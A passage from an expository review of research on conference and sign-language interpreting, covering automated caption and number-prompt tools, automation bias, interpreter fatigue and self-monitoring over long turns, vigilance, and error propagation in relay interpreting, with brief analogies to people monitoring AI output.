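Captions can also slow the interpreter down. In *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents?*, Yu and Shao (2025) had 24 advanced students interpret four speeches consecutively from English into Chinese, two of them with captions. The students had first completed five two-hour training sessions with the technology. With captions, they interpreted more faithfully but spoke more slowly and paused more often, and the overall quality did not change significantly.

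Two of the four speeches were in an unfamiliar accent. For these, according to Yu and Shao, captions could lead students to rely too heavily on the transcript, at the expense of their Chinese. Captions ought to be most useful with a difficult accent, but they are also hardest to check then, because a student who cannot make out what the speaker said has no independent way of knowing whether the transcript is right. A relay-taker who does not know the speaker's language has the same problem.

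All these interpreters were using systems or simulations that were right nearly all the time. Li and Chmiel (2024), in *Automatic subtitles increase accuracy and decrease cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, varied the quality. Twenty-three professionals interpreted a recorded speech in five conditions: without subtitles, and with subtitles that were 100%, 95%, 90% or 80% precise. Subtitles improved accuracy, and Li and Chmiel suggest that they should be at least 90% precise. Recordings of brain activity pointed to a lower mental load with subtitles, but the interpreters' own ratings did not.

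The interpreters spent more time looking at the subtitles than at the speaker, however precise the subtitles were. They may not have noticed how many errors there were, or may have thought imperfect subtitles were still worth reading.

### When the screen is wrong or blank

A precision of 90% is an average for a whole speech, so it does not show what an interpreter does when reading a particular wrong number. Two tests of SmarTerp, a prototype that displays names, numbers, acronyms and technical terms, come closer to showing this. The prototype made some errors of its own in these tests, though nobody planted any.

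In the first test, five interpreters worked from English into Italian with the tool. The tool displayed five items wrongly and missed three that it should have displayed. The interpreters also kept stumbling over seven items, such as people's job titles, that it was not designed to display. In the table, each case is one interpreter dealing with one item, and minor slips are mostly mispronounced names.

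| What the screen showed | Cases | Right | Wrong | Left out | Minor slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct item | 185 | 129 | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| A wrong item | 25 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, because the tool failed | 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the tool does not cover such items | 35 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 3 |

When the screen was wrong, the interpreters made an error 48% of the time, compared with 8% when it was right. Not all of these errors were copied from the screen, so the rate of straightforward copying was below 48%. A garbled prompt also confused interpreters into making new errors. When the speaker said that Madagascar had produced about 58,000 tons of nickel, the screen showed "58.00.00". One interpreter said 58 million tons, more than 20 times the world's annual production, and two of the five attached the figure to the wrong thing.

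When the tool failed to show an item, the interpreters nearly always left it out. For example, when the speaker listed the metals praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, the screen showed only praseodymium and terbium, and all five interpreters omitted dysprosium.

The figures probably exaggerate the effect of the tool's mistakes. The simplest passages contained none of these mistakes, so the items the tool got wrong were harder on average. Nobody interpreted the same speech without the tool, and interpreters might have missed dysprosium without it too. But some interpreters said they had stopped listening carefully for numbers because they expected to see them on the screen. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough.

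The second test involved ten practising conference interpreters and a corrected version of the prototype. This time the prototype displayed every number but one. Six of the ten interpreters left that number out, and one got it wrong.

Correct prompts could also mislead interpreters. The speaker gave Africa's gross domestic product as 3.42 trillion dollars, and the screen showed "bilione", the correct Italian for a trillion, which is seldom used and looks like the English "billion". Six of the ten interpreters said "miliardo", the Italian for a billion, giving a figure a thousand times too small. Two of them had first read "bilione" correctly from the screen and then changed it to "miliardo". They blamed the tool for the mistake. A prompt therefore has to be in a form that the interpreter will recognise at a glance. A human partner would perhaps have written "3.42 tn" or chosen a more familiar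 phrase.

Experiments on these tools have mostly measured accuracy on problem triggers, as Frittella and colleagues (2025) note. That leaves open whether an interpreter who reads a prompt loses something else nearby, which Gile's account of overload would predict. The second SmarTerp test contains several examples:

- The speaker mentioned the market value of AngloGold Ashanti and added that it was the largest mining company based in Africa. The interpreters handled the name and the figure well, but only one of the ten conveyed the added remark fully and correctly.
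- The speaker introduced "Ms Giovanie Biha", and four of the ten called her "Mr". The screen showed her name but not her title.
- After a figure for nickel in Madagascar, the speaker turned to Namibia's diamond production. The screen showed the number of carats but not the word "diamond". Six of the ten got the subject wrong, and one said that Namibia had produced 2.52 million of nickel.

The interpreters also scored much higher on lists of three technical terms (99%) than on complicated sentences that joined three terms (45%). The screen showed the terms in both cases, but not how they were related. The experiment again had no comparison without the tool, so the interpreters might have made these errors anyway. The errors still show that accuracy on the displayed items can be a poor guide to whether the audience received the right message.

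A rough calculation shows how reliable prompts need to be. Suppose that an interpreter gets 68% of items right without a prompt and 87% with a correct one, as in Chmiel and colleagues' experiment, and gets an item right a share c of the time when the prompt is wrong. If a share q of the prompts is correct, then

accuracy = 0.87q + c(1 − q)

In the worst case, the interpreter copies every wrong prompt (c = 0), and prompts help only if more than about 78% of them are correct (0.68 / 0.87). If the interpreter gets 44% of items right despite a wrong prompt (c = 0.44), as in the first SmarTerp test, the threshold falls to about 56%.

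These thresholds are low because the items are hard. If an interpreter gets 90% of easier items right alone and 95% with correct prompts, but copies every wrong prompt, about 95% of prompts must be correct before they help. Prompting only for difficult items may therefore be better. The calculation combines figures from different experiments and ignores missing prompts and errors in the surrounding sentence, both of which would raise the thresholds.

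### Partners and machines compared

Correct prompts seem to work about equally well whoever supplies them. The error rate was 59% lower for items that the acting partner prompted than for the others (13% versus 32%). The simulated number display cut errors by 69%. In an older study cited by Desmet and colleagues, interpreters who were given the text of the speech made 53 to 68% fewer errors in numbers and names. The interpreters, languages and scoring differed too much to rank the three kinds of help. All three put the right item in writing, where the interpreter could read it when it was needed.

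It is harder to compare how often a partner and a machine supply the right item. InterpretBank was 96% precise in 2021, and speech recognition has improved since. These experiments give no similar figure for real partners, because the only human partner had a script. A partner may mishear a number, or be reading the next speech when it comes up. But a partner who knows the subject can choose the right term for the context, which two interpreters in the second SmarTerp test saw as an advantage over the tool. A partner can also see that the interpreter is managing and write nothing, whereas the tool displays the item regardless. Most interpreters in the first test felt pushed to say whatever appeared, even when leaving it out or summarising would have been wiser.

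The experiments measure the delay in the machine's prompts but not in the partner's, though a partner must need a second or two to write down a long number. Eight of the ten interpreters in the second SmarTerp test thought the tool was too slow. Partners can get ahead of the speaker by writing out the names on a conference programme in advance, and software can do the same with a prepared list.

Three of the five interpreters in the first test said they would trust the tool more than a human colleague. One explained that a computer seems infallible, whereas a partner asked for help may just stare back blankly. Others liked that a tool does not get tired or go for coffee. One pointed out that the tool is easier to ignore than some colleagues because it takes no offence.

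Their trust in the tool did not always match their results. At least two of the five praised it for helping in passages where they had made serious errors. Only one used it selectively, looking away when he was losing the speaker's argument. He understood how speech recognition works and was one of the two who rated the tool least dependable. His case is only weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing how a system fails may help people use it more carefully.

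When asked how they would combine the tool with a human partner, the interpreters in the second test said they would mostly use the tool and keep the partner as a backup. The partner would help if the tool failed, check what it displayed, watch for implausible statements and explain the speaker's meaning when it was unclear. None of the experiments above tested such a team, in which the partner would still have to listen to the speaker as well as read the screen.

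## Measurements of fatigue and length of turn

The speeches in Chmiel and colleagues' experiment lasted about 16 minutes and those in Fantinuoli and Montecchio's lasted seven, so neither experiment measured how well people interpret, or use a prompt, after an hour of work. Interpreters normally hand over long before that. A few small studies have measured what happens when they don't, and there is some evidence on whether they notice their performance getting worse. This matters for live oversight because a tired monitor who feels fine will not ask for relief.

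### Interpreters who kept going

The recommended turn in conference booths was already half an hour when Barbara Moser-Mercer, Alexander Künzli and Marina Korac tested longer turns in a pilot study, *Prolonged turns in interpreting*, published in 1998. They scored the quality of the interpreting and measured the interpreters' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Korpal (2016), in *Interpreting as a stressful activity*, reports their conclusion that long turns may raise stress and lower quality, but warns that only five interpreters took part.

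On average, errors increased after the half-hour mark. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2005) reports that most of the increase was in errors of meaning, while grammar, style and intonation remained good. A listener who couldn't follow the original would therefore have had little reason to suspect errors.

Barbara Babbini Brasel had already tried something similar with sign language interpreters in California, in a study that Murphy included in *Selected Readings in the Integration of Deaf Students at CSUN* (1976). Five interpreters drew straws to decide how long each would work. One did no interpreting, and the others signed a recorded talk for 20, 30, 60 or 90 minutes. Four judges, including Brasel, tallied the errors. Every five minutes an assistant flashed a light behind the interpreter so the judges could mark the time.

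Performance began to decline at about 25 minutes, errors rose slowly after 30, and the increase became statistically significant after 60. At the start, the judges rated the 60-minute interpreter "good" and the 90-minute interpreter "outstanding", and both had lost two points by the end. The 90-minute interpreter's face went blank, she dropped more and more words she treated as inessential, and she took what Brasel called "bootleg" rests. When the speaker paused several times, errors fell suddenly but soon rose again.

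Brasel tested only one person at each length, so her results can't separate the effect of a longer turn from differences between the people. The 20-minute interpreter improved slightly, and explained that he had been nervous at the start. Brasel suspected that her two longest-working interpreters, both veterans, had paced themselves because they knew how long they would have to work. She also gave everyone a typing test before and after. Errors rose for all five people, apparently including the one who had not interpreted, so the increase is weak evidence of fatigue from interpreting.

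Hand and Mind Publishing's *Revisiting Brasel (1976)* (2011), part of a researcher's blog series, describes a later replication of Brasel's study. Hand and Mind Publishing's *Analysis #2* (2011) reports complete data for fourteen interpreters. Signs of fatigue increased fairly steadily, with an odd temporary recovery at around 20 minutes. In the researcher's reading, fatigue set in after 25 minutes in Brasel's study, in one by Gabrian and Williams (2009) and in the replication. The researcher recommends switching after 20 to 25 minutes, but nobody in the replication switched, so it could not show how much switching helps.

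The idea for the replication came from watching very skilled interpreters, who seemed to make their first self-corrections at about the twentieth minute. Self-corrections are an ambiguous sign of fatigue, because each one means that the interpreter made an error but also noticed it. An interpreter too tired to notice errors would correct fewer of them, and might look fresher on this measure than a few minutes earlier.

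### Whether interpreters notice the decline

The interpreters in the 1998 study decided for themselves when to stop. Mirta Vidal's *New Study on Fatigue Confirms Need for Working in Teams* (1997), an article for American court interpreters, explains that they were to continue until they could no longer deliver acceptable quality. In Vidal's account, errors were already rising during the first half hour, but most of the interpreters seemed unaware of this and worked for about another 30 minutes.

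Courts and professional bodies have since repeated this finding. NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality* warns that an interpreter may carry on for half an hour before realising that quality has dropped. *Team Interpreting BenchCard*, a guide for judges, says that errors often rise rapidly without the interpreter knowing. Neither adds new measurements, and the wording suggests that at least the first warning is based on the same five people.

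*Psychophysiological stress research* (1997), an overview of ways to measure stress at work, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes how overloaded simultaneous interpreters become somewhat careless, perhaps as a defence, and do not seem to notice. Both experts and novices judge their own output less reliably the longer they work.

One reason may be that a tired interpreter has less attention for self-monitoring. Tired interpreters may also mishear more often, and they can't catch those errors through self-monitoring.

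An arrangement that waits for interpreters to ask for relief doesn't help when they are making more errors but feel fine. NAJIT expects interpreters who can no longer meet the required standard to say so on the record, and tells court administrators to take such requests seriously because professionals make them only when they have real concerns. That may well be true, but interpreters who feel fine won't make the request. Switching at fixed times avoids this problem, and so would a partner willing to say "your turn is over". Likewise, somebody other than the person monitoring AI output would need to decide when that person's shift ends.

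### Interpreting from another building

In remote interpreting, interpreters work away from the meeting and follow it on a screen. The United Nations ran two full-scale trials, which Riccardi and Viezzi introduce in *The Interpreters' Newsletter* (2001). In January and February 1999, interpreters in Vienna worked for a meeting in Geneva over digital telephone lines. In April 2001, the UN tested satellite links in New York, but seated the interpreters elsewhere in the same conference centre to save money. Both trials used all six official languages throughout a normal session.

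Interpreters in these and similar trials complained of headaches, eye strain, and pictures that did not show what the interpreters needed to see when they needed it. They also did not feel that they were "there". But according to Moser-Mercer, none of these early trials examined how good the interpreting was.

In her own experiment, in April 1999, six interpreters in the French booth of a three-day meeting in Geneva alternated between working in the conference room and working from the university, watching the meeting on a 15-inch monitor. Two professional interpreters scored samples of the recordings, giving the most weight to errors of meaning. Five of the six interpreters scored better in the conference room, and the overall difference was statistically significant.

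Interpreting quality in the room stayed fairly even throughout a 30-minute turn, but at the university it began to fall after 15 to 18 minutes. That figure is surprisingly exact given that the judges had only three samples from each half-day, taken near the beginning, middle and end of a turn. It would be safer to say that the decline began somewhere in the second half of the turn.

Moser-Mercer thinks that experts in an unfamiliar setting tire sooner because they have to do consciously what they normally do by habit. If that is right, some of the disadvantage might disappear with practice. Someone monitoring AI output with a new tool might likewise find the first few shifts unusually tiring.

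Roziner and Shlesinger's *Much ado about something remote* (2010) describes a larger experiment on whether the European Parliament could use remote interpreting. Judges rated the remote and on-site work about equally, but the interpreters thought they had done worse remotely. Spinolo, Olalla-Soler and Muñoz report that quality did decline faster in the remote setting, though the two settings did not differ significantly overall.

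Interpreters can overrate or underrate their own work. During overlong turns, they missed a decline in quality that the judges found. When working remotely, they felt a loss of quality that the judges mostly did not find. A manager who scheduled breaks based on these impressions could keep comfortable interpreters at the microphone while they were making mistakes, and relieve uncomfortable ones who were still accurate.

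### Hormones, heart rates and questionnaires

Moser-Mercer's experiment also shows how hard the strain itself is to measure. The interpreters gave saliva samples for cortisol and filled in an anxiety questionnaire three times in each morning and afternoon session. Cortisol hardly differed between the two settings. Anxiety scores were generally higher at the remote site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Korpal nonetheless cites the study as showing that remote interpreting is more stressful. The difference in errors is much better evidence than either stress measure.

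Raised cortisol and heart rate are signs of arousal, which can be useful. Korpal describes work by Tatiana Klonowicz (1994), who found that interpreters' blood pressure and heart rate rose in a "mobilization wave", which she thought helped them prepare for the task and carry it out. So a researcher can't tell from these readings alone whether an interpreter is alert or struggling.

Physical measures don't always agree with one another, either. Korpal had ten trainees interpret one speech at about 107 words a minute and another at about 144. Their hearts beat faster during the fast speech, but their blood pressure did not differ significantly. Ingrid Kurz (2003) found that three novices had a faster pulse than two professionals but similar skin conductance, a measure of sweating. With so few participants, neither of her results is very secure.

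Questionnaires are better for finding out how the work feels, and only they can measure the feeling of not being in the room. But the answers may also reflect what people think they ought to say, or what they want for their profession. Half of the interpreters in Moser-Mercer's study said they would accept remote work with the equipment they had used. Most thought other interpreters would accept it, but only a third thought the profession should.

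None of these measures counts errors. If carelessness is a defence against overload, an interpreter's stress might even fall as errors increase, because the interpreter has stopped worrying about them.

Moser-Mercer infers fatigue from worsening error scores, so the effect of a difficult passage near the end of a turn could be mistaken for fatigue. Her design reduces this problem by comparing the same people at the same meeting, often with the same speakers. A stronger test would give several interpreters the same passages in different orders, so that each passage came early in the turn for some and late for others.

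### How much evidence there is for 30 minutes

Professional rules generally set turns of about this length. NAJIT's threshold for using a team is half an hour of simultaneous work, and it suggests that the two interpreters switch every 15 to 20 minutes. *Team Interpreting BenchCard* recommends a break every 20 minutes for a court interpreter who has to work alone, but calls this much worse than using a team. *Video Relay Service Interpreters' Experiences with Caller Behavior*, which concerns interpreters of telephone calls between deaf and hearing people, describes teams of two or three that switch every 20 minutes as generally accepted. In 2002, AIIC recommended shorter hours for remote work.

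NAJIT bases its thresholds partly on the 1998 pilot study, along with other organisations' standards and Gile's theory. The studies support limiting the length of a turn, but they are much less informative about where the limit should be, because an average from five people can hide a lot of variation. If five interpreters began to decline after 15, 20, 30, 40 and 45 minutes, the average would be 30 minutes, but two of them would have begun to decline before then and two could have continued for longer.

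The quality of Moser-Mercer's six on-site interpreters stayed steady through their half-hour turns, which shows that they could keep it steady for at least 30 minutes. She takes this as confirmation that half an hour is about an interpreter's normal span, but no on-site turn ran long enough to test whether quality drops after that.

Woodcock (2014), in *Investigating the effect of experience and time on kinematics during one hour*, reports that novice and experienced sign language interpreters moved similarly for the first 15 minutes of an hour and then began to differ. The novices may tire more easily, or may not yet know how to save effort. The study measured movement and didn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a 15-minute trial is too short to show how someone will hold up over an hour.

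Fatigue also depends on the speech. Brasel's interpreters recovered a little whenever the speaker paused, but a fast speaker with a list of figures gives interpreters no chance to recover. A limit of 20 to 30 minutes is a sensible precaution when the harm from a serious error may far outweigh the expense of a second interpreter. These studies can't show that 30 minutes is safe and 35 is not, or that 20 would be better. They offer even less support for NAJIT's 60-minute limit on consecutive work, because they all concern simultaneous interpreting or signing.

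Almost nothing is known about how interpreting for a whole day or a whole career affects people. The interpreting researcher Kilian Seeber told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that there was no real long-term study of what sustained overload does to interpreters' health. In his own study, people worked for 40 minutes in total, with a 15-minute break every 10 minutes, which is far less than an ordinary working day.

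### Does the partner get a rest?

Teams that switch interpreters every half hour assume that the partner recovers while listening. Korpal describes the AIIC Workload Study, which measured interpreters' blood pressure, heart rate and cortisol. Their stress was highest at the microphone and lower when they were helping a colleague. This fits Gile's view that a partner who isn't speaking has attention to spare.

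However, lower stress does not mean that the partner is still catching errors. To check, researchers would have to count the errors that partners notice early and late in their half hour, but all the fatigue studies above measured only the person who was interpreting.

The measurements also don't show how much rest an interpreter needs. Brasel noted that some people considered interpreters to be "resting" if they were doing other chores, while others wanted an hour off after every 20 minutes of work, and she called for research on recovery. Two interpreters who both listen properly between turns might get no real break in a three-hour session. At the Geneva meeting, each booth had three interpreters, two of whom worked while the third was off.

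Working together may still protect a pair from some effects of tiredness. Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued* describes an experiment with 171 army officer cadets who solved mathematical problems alone or in teams. Some were rested, and others were exhausted from drills, night watches and lack of sleep. Tired individuals did worse than rested ones, but tired teams did as well as rested teams. Team members can compare answers before settling on one, but interpreters have only a few seconds and one of the two is already talking, so the benefit in a booth is probably smaller.

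### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists began studying attention during long watches because wartime radar operators, who had to stare at a screen for hours, were missing signals. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened only 12 times in each half hour, or once in every 150 movements. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the later ones.

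Most of the decline had therefore happened by the second half hour. Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided this decline. This finding doesn't clearly support a half-hour turn for interpreters, because his watchers rested between turns and a booth partner doesn't fully rest.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people expect another and stop searching sooner.

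An interpreter at the microphone, by contrast, usually has too much to do. Every sentence needs a response, and an interpreter whose mind wanders will fall silent or lose track of the speech, which anyone can hear. The listening partner's silence is much harder to read, because a partner who has written nothing for ten minutes may have heard no errors or may have stopped paying attention.

However, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that people find watching demanding because they have to keep paying attention when nothing happens. Interpreters are less stressed away from the microphone, but that may not be true of a monitor who watches all day and never takes a turn producing output.

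If a speech had 100 problem triggers in 16 minutes and the interpreter got 32% of them wrong, the error rate for unprompted items in Chmiel and colleagues' experiment, a booth partner who gave no prompts would hear an error about every 30 seconds. If a machine interpreted the same speech and got 1% of the triggers wrong, its monitor would hear one error in 16 minutes, or about two in a half-hour turn. These errors would be much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps, and the monitor would also have to follow the meaning of everything in between. If the monitor missed one of the two, that alone would not show whether the monitor was tired or the error was hard to hear.

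## Experiments and recordings of relay interpreting

The interpreters in the fatigue studies could all understand the speaker. In a relay, the second interpreter usually can't, and the profession has long believed that this makes the interpretation less accurate and slower. The organisers of the Nuremberg trials kept relay for emergencies, although without it they needed twelve interpreters for four languages. Válková cites Peter Uiberall, who interpreted there, as saying that the main objection to relay was that the lawyers had to hear testimony soon enough to object to it.

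Few researchers have tested whether two interpreters in a row make about twice as many mistakes as one, as many people assume. The assumption is plausible, since 19% would be missing at the end if each interpreter lost 10% of what arrived and restored nothing. Pöchhacker calls the state of research "regrettably modest". Five of the studies in his reference list are master's theses, including Jennifer Mackintosh's from 1983 and Jozefien Maricou's 2018 comparison of recorded direct and relay interpreting. Giambagli's *L'interprétation en relais* (1993) also investigated experimentally whether relay loses information.

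### Ten interpreters and a fisheries debate

Interpreters usually cite Mackintosh's result. She recruited ten professional interpreters, eight of them AIIC members and two candidates for membership, and formed five pairs, each with one native speaker of English and one of French. A week beforehand, she told them they would be interpreting part of a European Parliament debate on fisheries.

In each pair, the French speaker interpreted an English speech into French, and the English speaker, listening only to that French, interpreted it back into English. They then reversed roles for a French speech. Mackintosh had divided each original into units of meaning. Impartial judges compared the direct and relay versions with the original and gave each version one point for every unit in which the speaker's intended message came through.

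She found no significant difference in loss between the direct and relay versions. The language made no significant difference either, although its effect looked stronger than relay's.

This is surprising, because the relay versions contained whatever the pivots had lost as well as whatever the relay-takers lost. But with only ten people, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. Five pairs working in two directions produce ten chains. Suppose relay loses an extra nine percentage points, as in the arithmetic above, and this loss varies between chains with a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment with ten chains would then detect the difference only about 40% of the time, or about 70% if the standard deviation were 10 points. Both figures are slightly too high, because the two chains from each pair involve the same two people and so are not fully independent.

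A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". In an invented example, if the average extra loss had been four points with a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval would have run from about −3 to +11 points, a range that includes both no harm and a doubling of a 10% loss. Mackintosh's result is still evidence against very large losses, because ten chains would probably have been enough to show it if relay-takers had been losing a third of what reached them.

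The conditions also favored relay. All the pivots were experienced, knew the topic in advance, and worked into their mother tongue, whereas a Czech pivot in Brussels usually works from Czech into another language.

The score sheet gave every unit the same weight, so a version could still score well when its argument was no longer coherent. When Mackintosh read the transcripts side by side, she found that the relay versions had changed in quality even though the scores barely differed. Válková complains that people who cite the thesis seldom mention this.

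### Two lists of causes

Mackintosh used the transcripts to list the causes of loss between the speaker and the pivot and, separately, the causes of loss between the pivot and the relay-taker. The two lists are not identical.

| From speaker to pivot | From pivot to relay-taker |
|---|---|
| Figures | Loss of coherence |
| Proper names | Weakened links between ideas |
| Sentences that need a new word order | Weakened signals of meaning |
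| Words with several meanings | Generalisation or abstraction |
| Searching for an uncommon word | Hesitation |
| Working out what "it" or "they" refers to | Separate points run together |
| Working out what the speaker implies | |

The causes on the left are properties of the original speech. Mackintosh thought that they would do less harm in the second link because the pivot has already dealt with them. The relay-taker's difficulties come instead from the pivot's version of the speech. A pivot who has to rearrange a long sentence may hesitate and drop the "because" that joined its parts. The relay-taker then hears two easy statements and has to guess how they are related.

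Válková adds omission to the second list, along with a tendency to make things more explicit than the speaker did. Mackintosh had also noticed this tendency. Relay-takers can't hear how the speaker stressed a sentence, and she suggested that they may feel a need to make the speech more coherent. A relay-taker who supplies a missing "therefore" may be restoring a connection the speaker intended or adding one the speaker didn't make.

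Both lists are hypotheses. Mackintosh did not count how often each cause led to a loss, and hoped that others would do so.

Her account doesn't fit numbers well. Although a pivot can simplify a sentence for the next interpreter, "2.5 million" is no easier to catch in the pivot's English than in the original.

### Four Czech speeches

Válková used Mackintosh's lists with a harder pair of languages. She chose four short speeches that Czech ministers had given at public sessions of the Council of the European Union in 2014 and 2016, on gifted children, large sporting events, open science and animal welfare. The recordings included English versions by Czech interpreters from the European Commission's interpreting service, which also serves the Council. These interpreters were interpreting from their mother tongue. Four people who had graduated from an interpreting course a year earlier then interpreted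 the English back into Czech, with only a short vocabulary list for reference.

Válková discusses examples and gives no totals, but some can be counted from her transcripts. The speech on gifted children contains five numerical items, and the pivot got all five right.

| Item in the speech | The four graduates |
|---|---|
| A plan for 2014 to 2020 | One right, one wrong, two left it out |
| €2.5 million a year | One right, two wrong, one left it out |
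| More than 200 competitions | Three right, one said "several hundred" |
| A conference every two years | Two right, one wrong, one garbled |
| The next one on 1 March 2017 | All four right |

That is 11 correct out of 20, or 55%, which is not strong evidence against relay. The students in Desmet and colleagues' experiment got 56.5% of numbers right when they interpreted directly and had no help. The languages and speeches were different, so the near match is partly luck, but inexperience and the ordinary difficulty of numbers could still explain most of what the graduates lost. Válková had no group interpreting the same speeches directly, and could not have had one because the chain began and ended in Czech.

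Pronouns also caused errors. One minister described a plan to extend a research information system and connect it to data repositories. By Válková's count, three of the four graduates misinterpreted the "it", and one of them rendered it as data being connected to data repositories.

### Inherited errors and new ones

An error in the final version may have come from the pivot or the relay-taker. The difference matters for reducing errors, because better relay-takers can do little about a fact that never reached them. Válková's transcripts contain clear cases of both. In the table, the first four problems began with the pivot and the last three with the graduates.

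| The minister's meaning | The pivot's English | The four graduates |
|---|---|---|
| New sports venues can go to waste | "construction of new sporting events" | All four restored buildings or facilities |
| Europe should develop its own talent and attract talent from outside | "developing and attracting talents from other regions than Europe" | Two repeated the mistake, one said "not only from Europe", one made a different mistake |
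| Every region now has a support system for gifted pupils | No mention of regions | None mentioned regions |
| The money pays for competitions and summer camps | "competition and contests" | None mentioned camps |
| The ministry spends €2.5 million a year | Correct | Two said half a million |
| Cooperation between the public and private sectors carries a certain risk | Correct | One said that such cooperation was important |
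| Some short-term effects are indisputable | "indisputable short-term benefits" | One called the benefits dubious |

The graduates corrected the error about venues because nobody can construct an event and the pivot's next sentence referred to venues. They could not restore the summer camps because nothing in the English indicated that anything was missing. The error in the sentence about talent was possible to notice but easy to miss. It is odd for a minister to say that Europe should develop talent from everywhere except Europe, but not odd enough to make an interpreter in a hurry stop and question it.

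Some drift is harmless. The minister who spoke about sporting events said that the world's largest stadium, near Prague Castle, was drowning in nettles. The pivot said weeds, and three of the four graduates said grass. Each word is a little more general than the last, as Mackintosh's second list would predict, and the listener still gets the point. The graduates were less careful with the rest of the story. One said that the Soviets had used the stadium, though the minister and the pivot had both said the Communist Party.

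These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show which kind of error is more common. To find out, a researcher would have to mark every error in the final version, trace each one to the link where it began, and compare the total with the number of errors in a direct interpretation into the same language. *Pivot translation* studies of written text have the advantage that nobody is working under time pressure.

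*Pivot translation and direct translation* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to two Polish versions of *Paranormal*, an Egyptian TV series. One translator produced subtitles from an English version, and another translated directly for a Polish voice-over. Earlier research had blamed pivot translation for weak style and frequent mistranslation. But jokes, swearing and cultural references are also hard to translate directly, so a poorly translated joke alone is not evidence against the pivot. The study therefore sets aside errors that came from the English and tests whether the indirect translator made more errors of their own than the direct translator.

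An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose that a direct translator makes 10 errors in a film, while an indirect translator inherits 8 from the English pivot and adds 10 new ones, for a total of 18. The indirect translator has worked as accurately as the direct one, and the 8 extra errors all come from the pivot. If the indirect translator had inherited 2 errors and added 16, the total would still be 18, but the remedy would be a better translator or an easier source text.

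With one translator on each side, differences in skill could produce either pattern. Subtitles are also limited by screen space and voice-overs by speaking time. A subtitler can replay a scene, which no relay-taker can do, so the results of such a comparison would not apply directly to interpreting in a booth.

The choice of comparison matters for spoken relay as well. Mackintosh compared the relay version with the pivot's version, which shows what the second link adds. A meeting organiser, however, has to choose between relay and the direct interpreting available. The alternative to relay through a Czech pivot may be a Finnish interpreter who learned Czech late and understands it imperfectly, and who could well lose more than the two links do.

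### Who could have noticed half a million

One of the two graduates who got the budget wrong said the ministry was trying to invest 500,000 euros every day, which is about 182 million a year, or 73 times the real figure. The other said only half a million. In a real meeting with a partner in each booth, several people might have caught these mistakes.

The pivot's partner would not have been one of them. That partner hears the minister's Czech and the pivot's English, and the figure was 2.5 million in both. Nobody in the pivot's booth normally listens to another booth's interpretation of the pivot's English.

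The relay-taker might have caught the error if it was a slip of the tongue, but not if it was a mishearing. The relay-taker's partner had a better chance, because they could have compared the pivot's English with the interpretation. The partner is therefore as useful as any other boothmate for catching errors that the relay-taker introduces.

After that, listeners have only common sense to catch the error. The next sentence in the speech said that the money paid for more than 200 competitions. At 500,000 euros a day, each competition would cost around 900,000 euros, which an attentive listener might find too much for a children's competition. At 500,000 euros in total, each would cost about 2,500 euros, which sounds reasonable, though the true figure is about 12,500. The larger error would therefore have been easier to notice, and a listener would probably have written down the smaller one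 without questioning it.

If the pivot had made the mistake, different people would have been able to catch it.

| Person | Mistake by the pivot | Mistake by the relay-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Yes, if it was a slip | No |
| Pivot's partner | Yes | No |
| Czech delegate listening to the English | Yes | No |
| Relay-taker | Only if implausible | Yes, if it was a slip |
| Relay-taker's partner | Only if implausible | Yes |
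| Final listener | Only if implausible | Only if implausible |

Czech delegates can act as checkers from outside the interpreting team. Válková mentions that delegates sometimes listen to the English version of their own side's speech to see how the interpreter has put things. They know what they meant better than any interpreter does, but they have no particular reason to check the Finnish version.

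A written copy of the speech would help everyone in the table, and Válková considers it essential to share one among the booths. A slide showing the figure might also help, but a relay-taker runs several seconds further behind, so the speaker may have moved on to the next slide.

Correcting a pivot's mistake is more valuable than correcting a relay-taker's, because every booth on relay repeats the pivot's mistake, while only one audience hears the relay-taker's. It is also more complicated, because when a pivot says "sorry, 2.5 million", each relay-taker has to recognise that this replaces the earlier figure and then announce the correction in the middle of a later sentence.

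### Recordings from the United Nations

Researchers can study self-correction in recordings without setting up an experiment. *Disfluency in relay and non-relay simultaneous interpreting* (Song and Cheung, 2019) compared relay and direct interpreting at UN General Assembly meetings. The relay output was shorter. Filled pauses, such as "um", were the most common break in fluency.

In relay, the interpreters also corrected wrong words and mispronunciations less often. They more often went back to clear up an ambiguity or fix the grammar, and more often abandoned what they were saying to say something else. Song and Cheung's labels for these repairs correspond to those Levelt developed from his speakers' descriptions of coloured dots.

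This pattern roughly fits Mackintosh's second list. If a pivot's sentences are loosely connected, the relay-taker may start a sentence one way, realize from the next phrase that the pivot meant something else, and have to start again. The pivot has already found words for anything obscure, which could explain why relay-takers made fewer lexical repairs.

Other explanations are possible. Fewer repairs of wrong words could mean that relay-takers chose fewer wrong words, or that they noticed fewer, as tired interpreters do. Shorter output could mean that content was lost, or that the pivot had already removed the repetitions. Because these were real meetings, nobody assigned speeches to relay at random. Interpreters work in relay when they don't know the speaker's language, so the speakers and languages may also have differed between the two groups.

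### What relay-takers want from a pivot

Complaints about relay are often about particular pivots. In interviews that Veronika Ageiwa carried out for a thesis in 2010, one EU interpreter said that some pivots were so good that a relay-taker could copy the structure of their sentences. Others, the interpreter said, passed the speech on undigested, which could overload the listener, and unclear pronunciation made it worse. The interpreter did not blame only the pivots, since they can only do so much with a bad speech.

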